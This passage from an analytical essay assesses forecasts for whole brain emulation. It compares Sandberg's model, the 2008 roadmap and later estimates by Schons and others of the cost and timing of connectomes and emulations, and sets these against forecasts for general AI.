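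These figures cover only the runs in which emulation arrived. In 20% of the runs, computer speeds levelled off before they were high enough. If those runs are included and the probability rises evenly between the published percentiles, the chance of emulation does not reach 50% until about 2072. The model assumes that someone can solve the neuroscience. Sandberg left out the probability that this is false because, he wrote, nobody can estimate it.

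The result depends heavily on the curve for computer prices, as his own variants show.

| Computer prices | Median arrival | Middle half | Hardware never sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data, levelling off (version 1.2) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Nordhaus's data, levelling off (earlier versions) | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | not applicable |

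Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the 2007 workshop, objected to an earlier version on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His main complaint was that its S-shaped curve soon brings the cost of computing to a floor. Version 1.2 includes a test without the floor, and surprisingly this makes emulation arrive much later. The test uses a plain exponential, which has to fit the whole history of computing, so it shows slower progress than the S-shaped curve, which can match the faster progress after 2000 before levelling off.

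A typical run of the main version has a level 5 model and a budget of about $32 million, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. If prices keep falling at the rate observed since 2008, that budget would buy the necessary computing speed in about 2059. This rough estimate is compatible with the median of 2064 for all three technologies together.

The scanning assumption looks more doubtful. Sandberg compared scanning to the Human Genome Project, an engineering task of about a decade. At the best net speed measured so far, a thousand of today's microscopes would take longer than that. The budget covers only the computer, so the cost of scanning never delays emulation in the model, although the 2008 roadmap named funding for scanning facilities as one of the two factors most likely to slow progress. Sandberg acknowledged this gap and wrote that readers should take the predictions with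 "a great deal of salt", since the inputs were largely his own guesses.

His breakdown by which bottleneck is solved last may be more useful than the median. If hardware arrives last, emulations of small animals will come first and give years of warning before a human one. If neuroscience arrives last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of no apparent progress. By then, computers might be so cheap that $1 million would run many emulations at once. The present looks more like this second case, at least for small animals, since insect-sized models already run on ordinary computers but researchers still lack the data to make them accurate.

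### Who paid for the progress

Sandberg and Bostrom expected some of the technologies to advance faster than others because their funding differed. Mass markets pay for computers, and for the games and virtual reality that would help to simulate a body and its surroundings. Research grants and niche uses pay for microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience, so these fields have fewer people and smaller, less steady budgets. Almost nobody outside emulation needs to handle large amounts of brain tissue, scan very large volumes or read the properties of neurons from images. They thought these tasks would need the most support and be the hardest to forecast.

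Computing speed per dollar followed its trend, but memory prices did not, even though memory has an equally large market. Commercial demand therefore keeps a technology improving but doesn't make its price predictable.

Work specific to emulation has lagged in several places, as the roadmap predicted. Machines cut tissue at about the 2008 pace in the largest mouse campaign, and nobody can yet read all the relevant properties of a neuron from a scan. But the prediction was wrong about automatic cell tracing and synapse detection. The roadmap grouped synapse detection with the work that was hardest to forecast, and it has improved greatly because of deep learning, which technology companies developed for other purposes. Multi-beam microscopes similarly came from the chip industry.

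The roadmap described this kind of spillover only for hardware, not for image analysis. Scientists were already using graphics chips designed for games, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a project can benefit from unrelated consumer demand if it adapts its software. A forecast that sorts technologies by who currently pays for them will tend to miss tools from outside the field, and those tools made the largest difference in connectomics.

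### Was computing the likeliest brake?

In their closing discussion, Sandberg and Bostrom named computing power for running simulations in real time and funding for large automated scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold back large simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a lack of data more fundamental. They describe current models as "severely data-constrained" and datasets that combine activity recordings and wiring maps from the same animal as exceptionally rare.

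In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, who led the 2025 report, argues that the central problem is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters, of which even a simple model has hundreds. He estimates that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, while the worm *C. elegans* has about 300. If computing power were the limit, researchers should have emulated the worm decades ago.

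By Schons's figures, electrodes in the 1980s could collect about 1,000 samples a second, and optical methods can now collect about 20 million by sampling a million cells 20 times a second. He calls this a thousandfold increase, but his figures make it 20,000-fold. Recording every neuron in a human brain would take 17.2 trillion samples a second, which recording methods would reach in the early 2080s at the pace of the last forty years. A human emulation by mid-century would therefore have to use preserved tissue to infer how neurons behave. Schons calls that approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it requires.

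The roadmap's view of what would hold back emulation is easier to defend for a human brain than for a worm. Schons estimates that even the simplest human model needs about 10 exaflops and 20,000 graphics processors, which would still spend most of their time moving data. The roadmap's statement also begins "If WBE is pursued successfully", and can be read as describing the obstacles that would remain once the neuroscience had worked, which it has not yet done even in the smallest animals.

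Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that extra funding can quite easily buy more microscopes and computers but does less for gaps in understanding. This matches the record since 2008. Supercomputers have reached human-scale simulations with invented wiring, but there is still no faithful emulation of a worm.

### What brain maps and simulations cost

The second brake, funding for scanning, was real, but human proofreading is the larger expense. Schons summarises a 2023 report on mapping a whole mouse brain by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. The report estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would work in parallel for about five years, and the whole project could last 17 years.

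Under the imaging estimate, each of the twenty microscopes would have to average about 160 million voxels a second, at one byte per voxel, to collect 500 petabytes in five years. That is more than six times the average speed the MICrONS microscopes sustained over six months, but half the net speed of the newest design.

If PATHFINDER's roughly 80-fold gain held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost between $90 million and $260 million. This explains why Schons now expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. He also describes a way to produce one in about five years for $100 million, which also relies on expansion microscopy and protein barcodes. Nobody has yet used any of these methods to map a whole mammalian brain.

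The largest programme under way has a smaller goal than emulating a human brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began BRAIN CONNECTS, which is meant to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain, or about 15 mm³, by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. If the programme succeeds, its scan will be larger than the 10 mm³ block that the roadmap proposed for its visual cortex experiment some twenty years earlier.

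Schons multiplies the mouse figures by 1,000 to estimate the cost for a human brain, which gives about $100 billion for the first connectome and tens of billions for each later one. Mapping every neuron in either brain for $1 billion would require the full cost to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, so that cost would have to fall 100-fold for a mouse and 100,000-fold for a human.

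Funders backed large brain simulations before large brain maps. Blue Brain began in 2005 and the European Human Brain Project in 2013, while the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain appeared only in 2024. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes a 2009 lecture in which Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. His deadline was therefore 2019, the year in which, on the roadmap's optimistic trend, $1 million would buy enough computing speed for a level 4 human model. The Digital Twin Brain, which has as many neurons as a human brain but mostly invented wiring, appeared several years later.

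By one estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide do this work, which fits the roadmap's expectation that emulation would have weak support of its own. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that academic laboratories are poorly suited to building large pipelines, and want focused research organisations and start-ups with reliable long-term funding to take on some of the work. Sandberg and Bostrom expected major companies to invest once the key technologies worked and a path to profit was visible, and noted that a company would want to own what it developed.

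### Dates given in 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the 2025 report, states that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive "within the decade", at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons gave more detailed estimates a few months later.

| | Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
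| Date | three to eight years from 2026 | 2030s | late 2040s |
| Cost | about $100 million | about $1 billion | tens of billions of dollars |
| Condition | funding, better recording, automated proofreading | success with a small brain | success with a small brain |
| Possible error | not stated | 10 times the cost, 10 years later | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. His margins for error put the human date between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. His cost estimate for a human emulation is also lower than his estimate of about $100 billion for the first human connectome, although a complete emulation should cost more than one of its parts. The lower figure makes sense only if scanning and computing become much cheaper before the work begins, and the connectome estimate assumes today's equipment prices.

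Schons's estimate of the late 2040s is close to the roadmap's mid-century, but it is for a more modest achievement. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and to be generic, without the memories or personality of any one person. The roadmap's basic idea was to scan a particular brain and make a model that behaves like it. On the roadmap's scale of success, a generic emulation with the full range of human behaviour and the ability to learn ranks one step below the emulation of an individual. Schons calls the transfer of a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder" and gives no date for it.

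In May 2026 the Allen Institute wrote that a human emulation was "likely a few decades away", and repeated the estimate of three to eight years for the fish and the fly. It said that emulating a human brain would need something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money, and that scientists would still have to infer what some neurons do. Its agreement with the 2025 report adds little evidence, because Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute is an author of that report. Schons bases his dates for small animals on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses informed by trends.

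The nearest date, 2034, will be the easiest to check. By then, the schedule requires a fly or zebrafish emulation that learns and passes tests on behaviour it was not fitted to. If none appears, the mouse and human dates that depend on it will have to move later as well. Schons does not expect AI to shorten the schedule much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be fixed, stained and scanned.

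### Overtaken by artificial intelligence?

The roadmap's introduction claims that emulation had an advantage over artificial intelligence, which had no clear measure of how far it was from success. The point about AI has held up. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that AI forecasters still lack benchmarks that resist saturation, and that much of their disagreement comes from differing definitions. But emulation turned out to have a clear measure only for its hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for judging a model and does not know which biological details it needs. The roadmap also listed the risk that another technology, such as AI, would overtake emulation, which now looks like the better judgement. According to Sarma and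 colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing trends now put human-level general AI in the 2030s, earlier than any of the dates for a human emulation. A large survey of experts gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sandberg's median date for emulation, 2064, falls between them.
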